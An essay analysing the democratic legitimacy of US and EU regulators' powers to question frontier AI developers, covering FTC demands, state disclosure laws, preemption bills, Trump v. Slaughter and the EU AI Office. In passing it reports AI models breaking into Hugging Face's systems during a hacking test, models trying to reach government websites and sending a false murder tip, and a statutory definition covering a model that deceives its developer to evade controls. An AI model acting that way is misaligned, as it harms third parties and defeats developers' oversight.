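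The FTC's October demand to Anthropic is unlikely to fail this test, because Congress expressly authorised the agency to send such demands. Anthropic would have a much stronger case if the FTC then used the answers to declare it "unfair" to release any model that had not passed a particular safety test, because the agency would be setting policy for a whole industry under a phrase from the 1930s. The doctrine therefore gives agencies a reason to demand information instead of making rules.

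Supporters of the major questions doctrine think it returns important choices to elected legislators. That is true if Congress then makes a choice, but Congress often does nothing, and the narrower reading of the statute becomes the policy by default. The doctrine also doesn't define a major question, so unelected judges decide which choices are important enough to send back.

### Three kinds of mandate

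An agency might rely on an old law with general wording, a law that Congress passed for another purpose, or a new law about AI, and the United States has tried all three. The new laws include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| Mandate | Who approved it | What developers must disclose | Who enforces it |
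|---|---|---|---|
| The ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Congress, in 1938, with civil investigative demands added in 1980 | Whatever each demand specifies | The FTC, through federal courts |
| The Defense Production Act reporting duty | Congress passed the Act in 1950; President Biden applied it to AI in 2023 | Training plans, security measures and safety test results | The Commerce Department, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
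| SB 53 | California's legislature and governor, in September 2025 | Safety plans, reports on new models, serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | California's attorney general |
| The RAISE Act | New York's legislature in June 2025 and its governor in December 2025, with later amendments | Much the same, plus a registration statement | New York's attorney general, alongside a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

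### The FTC's old and general mandate

The FTC's 1914 mandate covered only unfair methods of competition, and Congress added the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938. Democrats controlled both chambers each time.

Congress deliberately kept the wording of the FTC Act vague. When members debated the original Act, they concluded that any list of unfair practices would soon be out of date because businesses would invent new ones. Their prediction has held up, since the FTC can now use the same wording to investigate AI tests.

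Some justices think the words are too vague. In *Slaughter*, Roberts called unfair or deceptive practices "startlingly abstract", and Gorsuch went further. Mondaq's *Justices Roberts And Gorsuch Cast Doubt On The FTC’s UDAP Rulemaking Authority* reports that the law professor Jeff Sovern reads Gorsuch as doubting whether Congress may give the FTC such a power at all. Sovern also points out that Congress has added some guidance. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

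These conditions limit the FTC in the AI cases. Hugging Face could not reasonably have avoided a break-in by a model it didn't know existed. But its losses may not count as substantial consumer injury, since it was the victim of OpenAI's test and not a customer. OpenAI could also argue that testing a model's hacking ability helps everyone defend against it. The FTC might do better with a deception claim if a company overstated its safeguards to customers.

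The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC is investigating whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable models and whether they made misleading claims about safety. There is precedent for the question about precautions, because the agency has already used its power against companies that failed to protect customers' data. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also suggested that developers should be liable for harm if their instructions to agents in a cybersecurity test lead to a hack. No statute mentions that liability, and if the FTC imposed it on the whole industry, the decision would be more Ferguson's than Congress's.

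In the late 1970s, the FTC proposed restricting television advertising to children, which it considered unfair. In 1980, Congress passed a law that stopped the agency from pursuing that proposal on grounds of unfairness, but also gave it the power to issue civil investigative demands. So Congress had looked closely at how the FTC used its general mandate and still chose to expand its power to investigate.

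A 1980 law let the two chambers of Congress veto the FTC's rules without the president's agreement, and in 1982 they vetoed a rule that would have made used-car dealers disclose known defects. The Supreme Court ended such vetoes in 1983, and since *Slaughter* the FTC has also lost its former independence from the president. The veto covered only rules, not demands for information, but a legislator deciding in 1980 how far to trust the agency had good reason to consider both the veto and the agency's independence.

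### The borrowed defence mandate

President Truman signed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and Congress has renewed it many times. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) describes its usual purpose as letting the president make companies prioritise orders that national defence requires. Presidents have since used it for vaccines and medical supplies, baby formula and hurricane relief.

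The Act also lets the president collect information from companies, and earlier administrations had used this power to survey the industries that supply the military. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI used it to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. Anyone with a very large cluster of AI chips had to report that as well.

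In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make this a quarterly requirement. A company would have had to report any plan to train such a model or acquire such a cluster within the next six months, and then answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department never finished the regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

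No court decided whether the duty was lawful. A challenger would have argued that a Congress worried about steel and aluminium in 1950 had not agreed to the supervision of AI research. The tariffs case would now help that argument, but the tariffs failed because the emergency law didn't clearly mention them, whereas the Defense Production Act explicitly mentions gathering information. Filing a report also costs a developer far less than a tariff costs an importer. The duty would probably have survived if the government could show a real connection to defence, which isn't hard to show for models that can attack computer networks.

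The order's democratic basis was weaker than its legal one. Congress never voted on whether AI developers should report their safety tests. The president made that decision alone, though he was elected and voters could respond to it. Voters had a clearer say in ending the duty than in creating it, because the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so after winning.

A borrowed law can also serve officials with different aims. In 2023, one president used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on the safety of their models. In February 2026, AP reports, the next president's Defense Department threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to supply its models for unrestricted military use, overriding the company's own safety limits. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had used the Act to make a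 company produce something the company considered unsafe. Those who approved of the 2023 reporting duty should have expected something like this, because a president they distrusted could later use the Act's broad wording too.

The Trump administration's instruction to report incidents seems to rest on no mandate. It came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that the president had announced in a social media post on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying an Axios report, notes that nothing was specified about how officials would check compliance or what penalties they could impose. The Defense Production Act could perhaps support the instruction, but the administration would have to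 invoke it first.

### Specific mandates in California and New York

The legislators who voted for SB 53 and the RAISE Act knew they were voting on what AI developers must disclose. Large majorities in both state legislatures approved the bills after months of public argument. The officials who enforce these laws therefore have a much more direct claim to voters' approval than the FTC has, at least among voters in those two states.

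The laws apply mainly to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the laws in detail and finds their provisions nearly identical. Each company must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Every quarter, it must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

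The California and New York laws differ most on incident reporting, registration and whistleblowers. California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives it 72 hours. Both cut this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Of the two, only New York requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years. California's law protects employees who report dangers and makes companies provide an anonymous channel for them, which New York's does not.

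California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature had first passed a tougher bill that barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban, reduced the fines and copied much of California's law. The amendments kept the duties to disclose, which politicians evidently found easier to agree on than a limit on releasing models.

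### Where specific mandates break

A specific law can miss an event that people later wish it had covered. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but it had a gap that the FTC's old, vague mandate did not. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in involved none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models might have met that description, but the company would have been the first to judge whether they had.

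Other gaps come from words that the legislators left open. Both states make developers assess a model before they use it "extensively" inside the company, but as Kwon and Casper point out, neither law defines the word, so a company could treat months of heavy use as continued development. The company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. Each adjustment is minor, but by March the system may be able to do far more than it could in January.

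The quarterly reports are summaries, so officials see the company's conclusions but not the test data behind them. A false summary is a violation, but neither law gives the state an independent way to check whether a summary is accurate.

Kwon and Casper describe a deeper problem with models that a company uses only internally. A regulator normally determines whether the law covers a company, then demands information, then decides whether the company has complied. For an internal model, the regulator can't complete the first step. Whether the law applies depends on how much computing power the company used, what the model can do and how staff use it. The regulator can get this information only from the company, and it has no authority to demand it until it has shown that the law applies.

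Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights when the Energy Department asked, but the department would need to know which developers to ask. The bill's main penalty would be a ban on releasing a model whose developer hadn't complied. That ban wouldn't affect a company that kept its model in-house, and such a company could break the law for years without anyone noticing.

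American courts have partly solved the problem that a regulator may need a company's records to find out whether it has a right to them. In *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), the Labor Department wanted payroll records from a shoe manufacturer to find out whether a law on wages and hours covered some of its plants. The company said that the law didn't cover them, so the department had no right to the records. The Supreme Court held that the department could get the records before deciding whether the plants were covered. A regulator with a general power to demand documents can therefore often use it to establish its own jurisdiction, but the legislature has to grant that power, and a right to receive quarterly summaries does not include it.

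Not knowing what to ask is harder to fix. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and any official could name most of them, so the lack of a register of developers matters less than it might in another industry. It is harder to find out about models that a company has never announced. New York's registration rule identifies developers but doesn't reveal what models they have.

The abandoned 2024 proposal was better designed on this point than either state law because it would have made companies report large computing clusters as well as models. A cluster is hard to hide because it needs a building, thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers and a lot of electricity. If a company had a cluster but had reported no model trained on it, an official would know what to ask next. A state could copy this and require companies to list every model above a certain amount of training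 compute, whether or not they planned to release it, without disclosing secrets about how the models work.

### Whether Congress should replace the state laws

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law on what frontier developers must disclose. It has spent more effort on whether to stop states from passing their own laws (preemption). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes two failed attempts in 2025. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and supporters later failed to attach one to the annual defence bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

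A more serious proposal came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while letting them regulate how people use it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that, in return, licensed private auditors would have checked developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. Violations could have cost developers $1 million a day.

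Using private auditors would delegate the power further. Under *Consumers' Research* this is probably lawful as long as a government office supervises the auditors and makes the final decisions. Its legality would be much more doubtful if an auditor's finding led automatically to a penalty. The auditors would also know far more about the systems than the officials supervising them, since only the auditors would have seen them.

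The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was still waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Trahan's office said then that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" under the plan.

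The midterm elections changed the bargaining over the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

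There is a good democratic argument for a national law. A model trained in San Francisco can break into a computer in Ohio, and nobody in Ohio voted for the legislators who wrote SB 53. Congress is the only American legislature that all the affected voters elect. But preempting state laws without an adequate replacement would cancel duties that two state legislatures debated and approved, and leave the FTC with only its general mandate from 1938. Trahan's newer version avoids this by setting a national minimum.

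Developers object that they would have to follow several states' rules. This objection is strong when states regulate what a model may do, because two states could require incompatible things. It is much weaker for disclosure, because a company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline and can usually send both states the same report.

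## Agencies in which few officials decide

Until Congress passes its own law, the FTC holds the main federal power to question AI developers. In late 2026, the agency has only two commissioners for its five seats, Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans.

### How five commissioners became two

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Lina Khan, the Democratic chair, resigned a few weeks later, as outgoing chairs usually do. In March Trump fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused them of none of these, and told them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Meador, a Republican, took a seat soon afterwards, but Melissa Holyoak, another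 Republican, left in November 2025 to become interim US attorney for Utah, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

The FTC Act, as published on govinfo, gives commissioners seven-year terms and allows no more than three of them to belong to one party, but it doesn't require a president to fill the other seats. Kelley Drye's *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?*, a law firm's note from the day after Trump dismissed the Democratic commissioners, concluded that he could in theory leave their seats empty, but expected a lawsuit.

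The Act also sets no minimum number of commissioners for a decision and lets the remaining members use all the agency's powers when seats are vacant. For many years the FTC followed the common-law rule that a majority of the whole body had to take part. In September 2005 the commissioners lowered that threshold without a vote in Congress. Now only a majority of the sitting commissioners who are not recused must take part.

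| Commissioners in office | Stepping aside | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Five | None | Any three can meet, and two of those three can carry a vote |
| Two | None | Both, if they agree; a tie stops the action |
| Two | One | The other commissioner alone |
| Two | Both | The general counsel, if the decision would not harm the parties |

The general counsel could not use the last arrangement to question a developer, because the statute requires a commissioner's signature on every demand.

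The old rule guaranteed that a third commissioner had seen the file and could publish a dissent, though two votes were still enough to decide.

The FTC made decisions with the votes of only one party before the present Commission. In 2017, in the last weeks of the Obama administration, two Democrats voted 2–0 to file a complaint while the only Republican did not take part. Three Democrats approved the FTC's ten-year resolution on AI investigations in November 2023. The same three voted in January 2024 to require Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to describe their AI investments and partnerships, according to the FTC's announcement. The Republican seats were then empty because their holders had resigned, and the Senate confirmed replacements that March. A president who dismisses the other party's commissioners can leave their seats empty indefinitely.

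### One signature

Under the U.S. Code, a commissioner may sign a demand only "pursuant to a Commission resolution". Staff lawyers who want to question a company must therefore normally ask the commissioners for a resolution first, as the National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update* (2023) explains.

A blanket resolution such as the one from 2023 removes that step for a whole subject. The FTC said at the time that the Commission would still decide when to issue demands, but the statute requires only one commissioner's signature while the resolution is in force. If the October 2026 demands were issued under that resolution, a Republican signed them using authority that three Democrats had approved, and his colleague didn't have to vote. Press accounts of the demands mention no vote and don't name the signer.

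The commissioners handled the study of personalised pricing more openly. The law firm Hunton (2026) reports that Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 on 28 October to issue the study's Section 6(b) orders. Resolutions for such studies can also be specific. The FTC's 2025 *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* covers firms that offer AI companions and limits the questions to their advertising, safety and data handling.

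A voter who dislikes the pricing study therefore knows who approved it. For the demand to Anthropic, she has only two people to guess between. With a full Commission, she could not tell which of the five commissioners had signed or whether the others agreed.

### Whether someone else may sign

Subdelegation occurs when a body passes on a power that was delegated to it. In *Cudahy Packing Co. v. Holland* (1942), the Supreme Court considered whether an official may subdelegate the power to issue subpoenas. Congress had given the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division the same subpoena power as the FTC, and a regional director had signed a subpoena for a meat packer's records. The Court held 5–4 that the head of the division could not delegate this power. The statute expressly let him delegate inspections but did not mention delegating subpoenas, and Congress had removed a clause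 that would have allowed it. Chief Justice Stone added that officials could easily use the power oppressively if an agency delegated it freely.

In *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co.* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the federal price control office to let its district directors sign subpoenas. The office's statute gave its head broad power to make rules, and Congress had not removed any clause about delegation. The result also makes practical sense because the office policed prices nationwide, and one person could not have read every subpoena.

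Together, the cases mean that an agency head can usually delegate work unless Congress has indicated otherwise. A reorganisation plan in the U.S. Code (2016) lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) delegate many of its functions to one commissioner or to employees, whose decisions count as the Commission's own if the commissioners decline to review them. The 1980 law explicitly excludes signing demands from this arrangement, "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

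This exception adds little work in AI cases, because there are few frontier developers and a commissioner has time to read each demand. It means a Senate-confirmed official signs every order, but it can't ensure that the official reads all 50 pages or thinks hard about whether the staff picked the right company.

### The 2026 investigation

CBS News reports that the FTC began its inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer and sent both companies civil investigative demands on 14 October. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency also planned to question top executives and to send demands to third-party AI organisations later.

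The FTC can demand information from a third party that isn't under suspicion, because the statute covers anyone who may hold relevant information. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that helped assess the Hugging Face break-in, would be an obvious recipient of such a demand. Its notes could show what OpenAI told outsiders and when. But evaluators depend on developers for access, and a developer may show them less if it expects the FTC to read their notes.

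The demands for testimony followed on 26 October. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that executives at Anthropic had received them, as had people at other AI companies, which the spokesperson did not name. The FTC cannot make the companies testify before Congress, although CBS News wrote that it could. FTC witnesses answer an agency investigator in a closed room, where the law admits only their lawyer, the officer taking the testimony and a stenographer. Only the witness may get a copy of the transcript from the agency, and sometimes the FTC lets the witness read it but not keep it. Voters therefore learn much less from this testimony than they did from Jensen Huang's interview with the House, which the committees published within three days.

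A company that objects to a demand has 20 days to ask the Commission to narrow or cancel it, or less if its answers are due sooner. The deadline for the disputed parts is paused while the Commission decides, but the company still has to answer the rest. In 2026 this means asking Ferguson and Meador to reconsider an order that one of them signed. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

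The FTC's stated reason for the inquiry is consumer protection. Its requests for marketing materials and privacy policies fit that reason well, since those documents could show whether a company misled its customers. Ferguson's concerns are broader. Curi reports that Ferguson shares other administration officials' view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, which a company could do without deceiving anybody.

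Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the force seems more interested in promoting American industry than in regulating it. Hunton notes that the FTC's pricing orders even use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI. Ferguson's two jobs therefore involve both helping AI companies succeed and investigating them. He could also use the FTC's binding demands to get information that the force can only request.

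### Two views of who should control commissioners

Slaughter sued over her dismissal, and the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs officials to act for him because he can't do all the work alone. If those officials could defy him and keep their jobs, he would no longer control the power voters hold him responsible for.

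Roberts relied heavily on Alexander Hamilton's argument against government by committee. When several people share power, each can blame the others, and the public can't tell who is responsible for a bad decision. Roberts wrote that people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when one president is in charge.

He also denied that the FTC had ever been free of politics. An agency that doesn't fear the president tends to pay more attention to Congress, which controls its budget. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes a blunter version from James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations. Burnham argued that independent agencies have never existed because every agency has to belong to one of the three branches.

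The point about Congress is probably right, but it is a weak democratic objection to independence, because voters elect Congress too, and Congress wrote the FTC's mandate.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, accepted that officials should answer to the president but thought government also needs continuity and impartiality. James Madison had suggested in 1789 that the president should perhaps not be able to remove at will an official whose work was partly judicial. Sotomayor wanted Congress and the president to balance these values case by case, as they had for over a century.

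She also explained why the FTC's other safeguards depended on protection from dismissal. Without it, a president could get around the limit on party members by firing everyone from the other party, cut short a seven-year term, or reduce a commission to its chairman alone. Congress had combined these safeguards, she wrote, so that no president could turn an agency against political enemies or use it to favour allies.

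Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but shared some of this worry. He wrote that a business "out of favor" with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third, all under the same president. Anthropic's position in 2026 illustrates his concern. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, the FTC was questioning it, and it needed the Securities and Exchange Commission to clear its sale of shares. There is no public evidence that anyone coordinated these decisions, but one president can now dismiss the officials who make all of them.

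The ruling may also affect the staff who suggest which companies to question. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees. The majority did not decide that point, but Gorsuch noted that the government had already moved tens of thousands of jobs into a category with weaker protection from dismissal.

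### Testing both views against selective investigation

Officials can abuse an investigative power by investigating a company because they dislike it, or by sparing one because they like it. Anthropic warned in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC's demands for testimony from Anthropic executives appear to confirm that warning, according to *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

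The evidence for this is thin. OpenAI received a document demand of similar length on the same day as Anthropic, and people at other companies also received orders to testify. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so they tend to list anything that might go wrong. The FTC also had ordinary reasons to question Anthropic. Earlier in October, the public had learned that Anthropic's models had tried to access government websites and had sent the false murder tip.

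The way news of the investigation came out is harder to excuse. The FTC normally keeps such investigations confidential, but its spokesperson named Anthropic, and only Anthropic, on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. The agency may simply have been answering a reporter's question, but it could have declined to name anyone.

Observers can use the consumer-protection rationale to judge over time whether the FTC is being fair. If the agency cares about misleading safety claims, it should put similar questions to every large company that makes them. Questions about Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department, or about its executives' politics, would not fit the rationale. The FTC would also need to explain a long gap between its treatment of Anthropic and its treatment of a rival with similar incidents.

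Suppose the president really had told Ferguson to go after Anthropic. On Roberts's view, voters would at least know whom to blame, since no commissioner can now claim to have acted independently. That is better than an arrangement in which the White House and the Commission could blame each other. But the Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters can't vote him out. They could punish his party instead, if they heard about the order and cared more about it than about prices or immigration.

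Favours are even harder for voters to punish, because a decision to leave a company alone usually produces no document and no news story. Elections also do little to protect an unpopular company. Most voters might be happy to see an AI developer harassed, in which case the president would gain votes by harassing it.

On Sotomayor's view, Slaughter and Bedoya would still have been at the FTC when it opened the inquiry. They could have read the file and said publicly that the agency was singling out Anthropic. The threat of such a statement might have been enough to discourage a bad demand. But a Republican majority could have outvoted them, and the blanket resolution might have made a vote unnecessary for ten years after 2023.

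Independence also gave less protection from presidents than its defenders sometimes suggest. The FTC's five seats have seven-year terms, so an average of nearly three become vacant during a four-year presidency. A president who fired nobody could therefore usually appoint a majority before the next election, and could choose the chair at once. Sotomayor herself cited the change in the FTC's priorities with each recent administration as evidence that independent agencies still answer to presidents.

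Independence didn't guarantee neutral commissioners either, because a law that protects impartial commissioners from a vindictive president also protects those who favour their friends. The 1935 case that first protected FTC commissioners concerned William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman whom Franklin Roosevelt had fired. Gorsuch noted that Humphrey had close ties to timber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

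Roberts's argument is strongest for general policy, such as how much effort the FTC should put into AI safety. Voters can form a view about such a policy, and a president who campaigned on it should be able to carry it out. His argument is much weaker for choosing individual targets, where the facts are secret and a popular decision may still be unfair. Sotomayor has the better argument there, mainly because a dissenting commissioner could see the facts that voters can't.

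### What Congress could change

Congress can no longer protect FTC commissioners from dismissal, but it can still make rules about how they make decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for agencies.

One option is a fixed quorum. If the law required three commissioners to take part, Ferguson and Meador could not have sent the October demands until a third joined them. The Senate could then stop the agency from acting by refusing to confirm anyone. A president who wanted the FTC to leave AI companies alone could do the same by dismissing commissioners until too few remained. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, lost its quorum when Trump fired one of its members in January 2025, and it could not decide cases for most of that year.

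Another option is to require more than a simple majority. The Commission has five seats, and no party may hold more than three, so a four-vote rule would make every demand depend on someone from outside the largest party. The law would have to fix the number at four, because a rule of two-thirds of those in office would achieve nothing now. Ferguson and Meador are the only commissioners, and together they would meet it.

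The Federal Election Commission has six seats, with no more than three members from either party, and needs four votes to open an investigation, so it often deadlocks. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can slow an agency or stop it from acting at all.

Congress could also require at least one commissioner from each main party to take part in every investigation. This would close the loophole that lets a president leave the other party's seats empty. The president would still choose who filled them, though, and might pick someone from that party who rarely disagreed with him. Presidents have customarily let the other party's Senate leaders suggest names, but they could easily stop doing so.

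All three rules make it harder to send a demand, so they protect companies from harassment but don't stop officials from doing them favours. The rules also help companies that deserve investigation. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, for example, a developer would benefit from every month the commissioners spent waiting for a colleague.

An easier reform would require a recorded vote on each investigation, with the company's name kept confidential at first if necessary. The commissioners already vote on Section 6(b) studies, and two people can hold a vote in an afternoon. This wouldn't stop Ferguson and Meador from agreeing on a bad target, but the record would show how each of them voted, and a future commissioner of either party could find it.

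It would also make sense for Ferguson to stay out of AI investigations while he co-chairs the president's task force. But under the present quorum rule, Meador would then decide alone. A rule against conflicts of interest works only if the agency has enough commissioners to take over from one who steps aside.

*Slaughter* may also have left room for Congress to set up an AI incident board whose members the president could not dismiss at will. The majority said that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions, and repeated the older suggestion that some investigative powers belong in that category. The board would gather facts and report to Congress, with no power to fine anyone or make rules.

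If a developer refused to answer, the board might have to ask the Justice Department to sue, because the majority treated the discretion to seek relief in court as a core executive power. That would give the president a veto over difficult cases. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, whose main job is to investigate chemical accidents, among the agencies likely to lose their independence. An AI board would probably face a lawsuit over its independence too. It might still be worth trying, because most developers would probably answer without a court order.

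### Elected attorneys general

Voters in 43 US states directly elect their attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. This gives them a much more direct say than they have over the FTC, whose commissioners are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, although an attorney general's office has fewer decision-makers. Most state legislatures have passed consumer protection laws modelled on the FTC's, and these commonly let the attorney general demand documents and testimony before suing.

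Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its October demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. In August 2025 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, sent civil investigative demands to Meta and to Character.AI, a company that makes AI companions, over chatbots that he said posed as mental health tools.

A Texan who thinks Paxton's demands were abusive knows whom to blame, which is what Roberts wanted from a president. She can also vote for attorney general separately, without weighing that choice against foreign policy. Few voters follow what their attorney general does, but few follow the FTC either.

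Direct election doesn't prevent selective investigation, and may encourage it. Paxton was running for the US Senate when he sent those demands, and a fight with a technology company is good publicity. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general and elected the previous November, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He said the rankings might deceive consumers, but his letters look much more like punishment for an opinion. Courts can block some retaliatory demands, but only after the company has paid lawyers to fight them.

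An attorney general also answers to the voters of only one state. A demand from Texas can lead a developer to change a model that people use everywhere, and Californians have no say in that demand. Several attorneys general acting together, as in the suit against OpenAI, represent more people, but even eight states leave out most of the country.

The main advantage of state attorneys general is that there are many of them. If the president told the FTC to drop an investigation of a friend's company, the attorney general of a state controlled by the other party could still demand information from it. She doesn't need the FTC's agreement, and the president can't dismiss her. Having many attorneys general also exposes companies to more harassment, since a developer has to worry about the most hostile one in the country instead of the average one. But voters are least likely to notice abuse when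 an investigation is dropped as a favour, and none of the proposed changes to the FTC's voting rules would prevent such favours. If Congress overrides state AI laws, it should therefore leave state attorneys general the power to demand information.

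## How the European Union's power reaches AI developers

The European Commission demands information on behalf of 27 countries, whereas a US state attorney general does so on behalf of one state's voters. Most of the leading developers the Commission questions are American or Chinese, so it has to justify its demands both to the Europeans it acts for and to foreigners who had no part in choosing it.

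### From European voters to the AI Office

European voters influence the Commission by electing the 720 members of the European Parliament and the national politicians whose governments sit in the Council of the EU, the other half of the legislature. The countries' leaders propose a Commission president, whom Parliament must approve. Each government then nominates one commissioner, and Parliament questions the nominees before it votes on the whole team. In 2019 its committees rejected three nominees, whose governments sent replacements.

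Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, was Finland's nominee. A voter in Lisbon had no influence over the Finnish government but could help elect the Parliament that approved her. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, and its officials work under her. An unbroken chain of the kind German constitutional lawyers look for therefore connects voters to a request for information, though few Europeans could describe each step.

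Votes for the European Parliament count for more in some countries than in others. Germany has one member for roughly 870,000 people, while Malta has one for fewer than 100,000. This is a difficulty for theories like Christiano's, which base legitimacy on an equal say. The Council corrects some of the imbalance, because most laws need the support of governments that represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

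The Commission's mandate is much more recent than the FTC's. Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it that May. In 2026, Parliament voted to amend the Act on 16 June (Council of the EU, *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The legislators had a chance to withdraw the Commission's power to question model developers weeks before the Commission could first enforce it, but they left it in place while postponing some of the Act's other rules.

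### Who may ask, and for what

Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator that wants a developer's documents under this chapter must ask the Commission to obtain them. Companies therefore avoid separate questioning by 27 member states, but Dutch voters, for example, can't get tougher questioning under the Act just by electing a stricter national government.

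Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to check whether developers are complying. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it works, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

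According to Mondaq, when the Commission requests information it must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. This resembles what the FTC must state, but the Act does not require a commissioner to sign the request or anyone at the company to swear that the answer is complete.

Article 91 doesn't cover spoken testimony either. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff. According to Mondaq, that power applies to inspections of AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. Officials could perhaps use it to ask OpenAI's engineers about ChatGPT, but it would be hard to apply to an unreleased research model.

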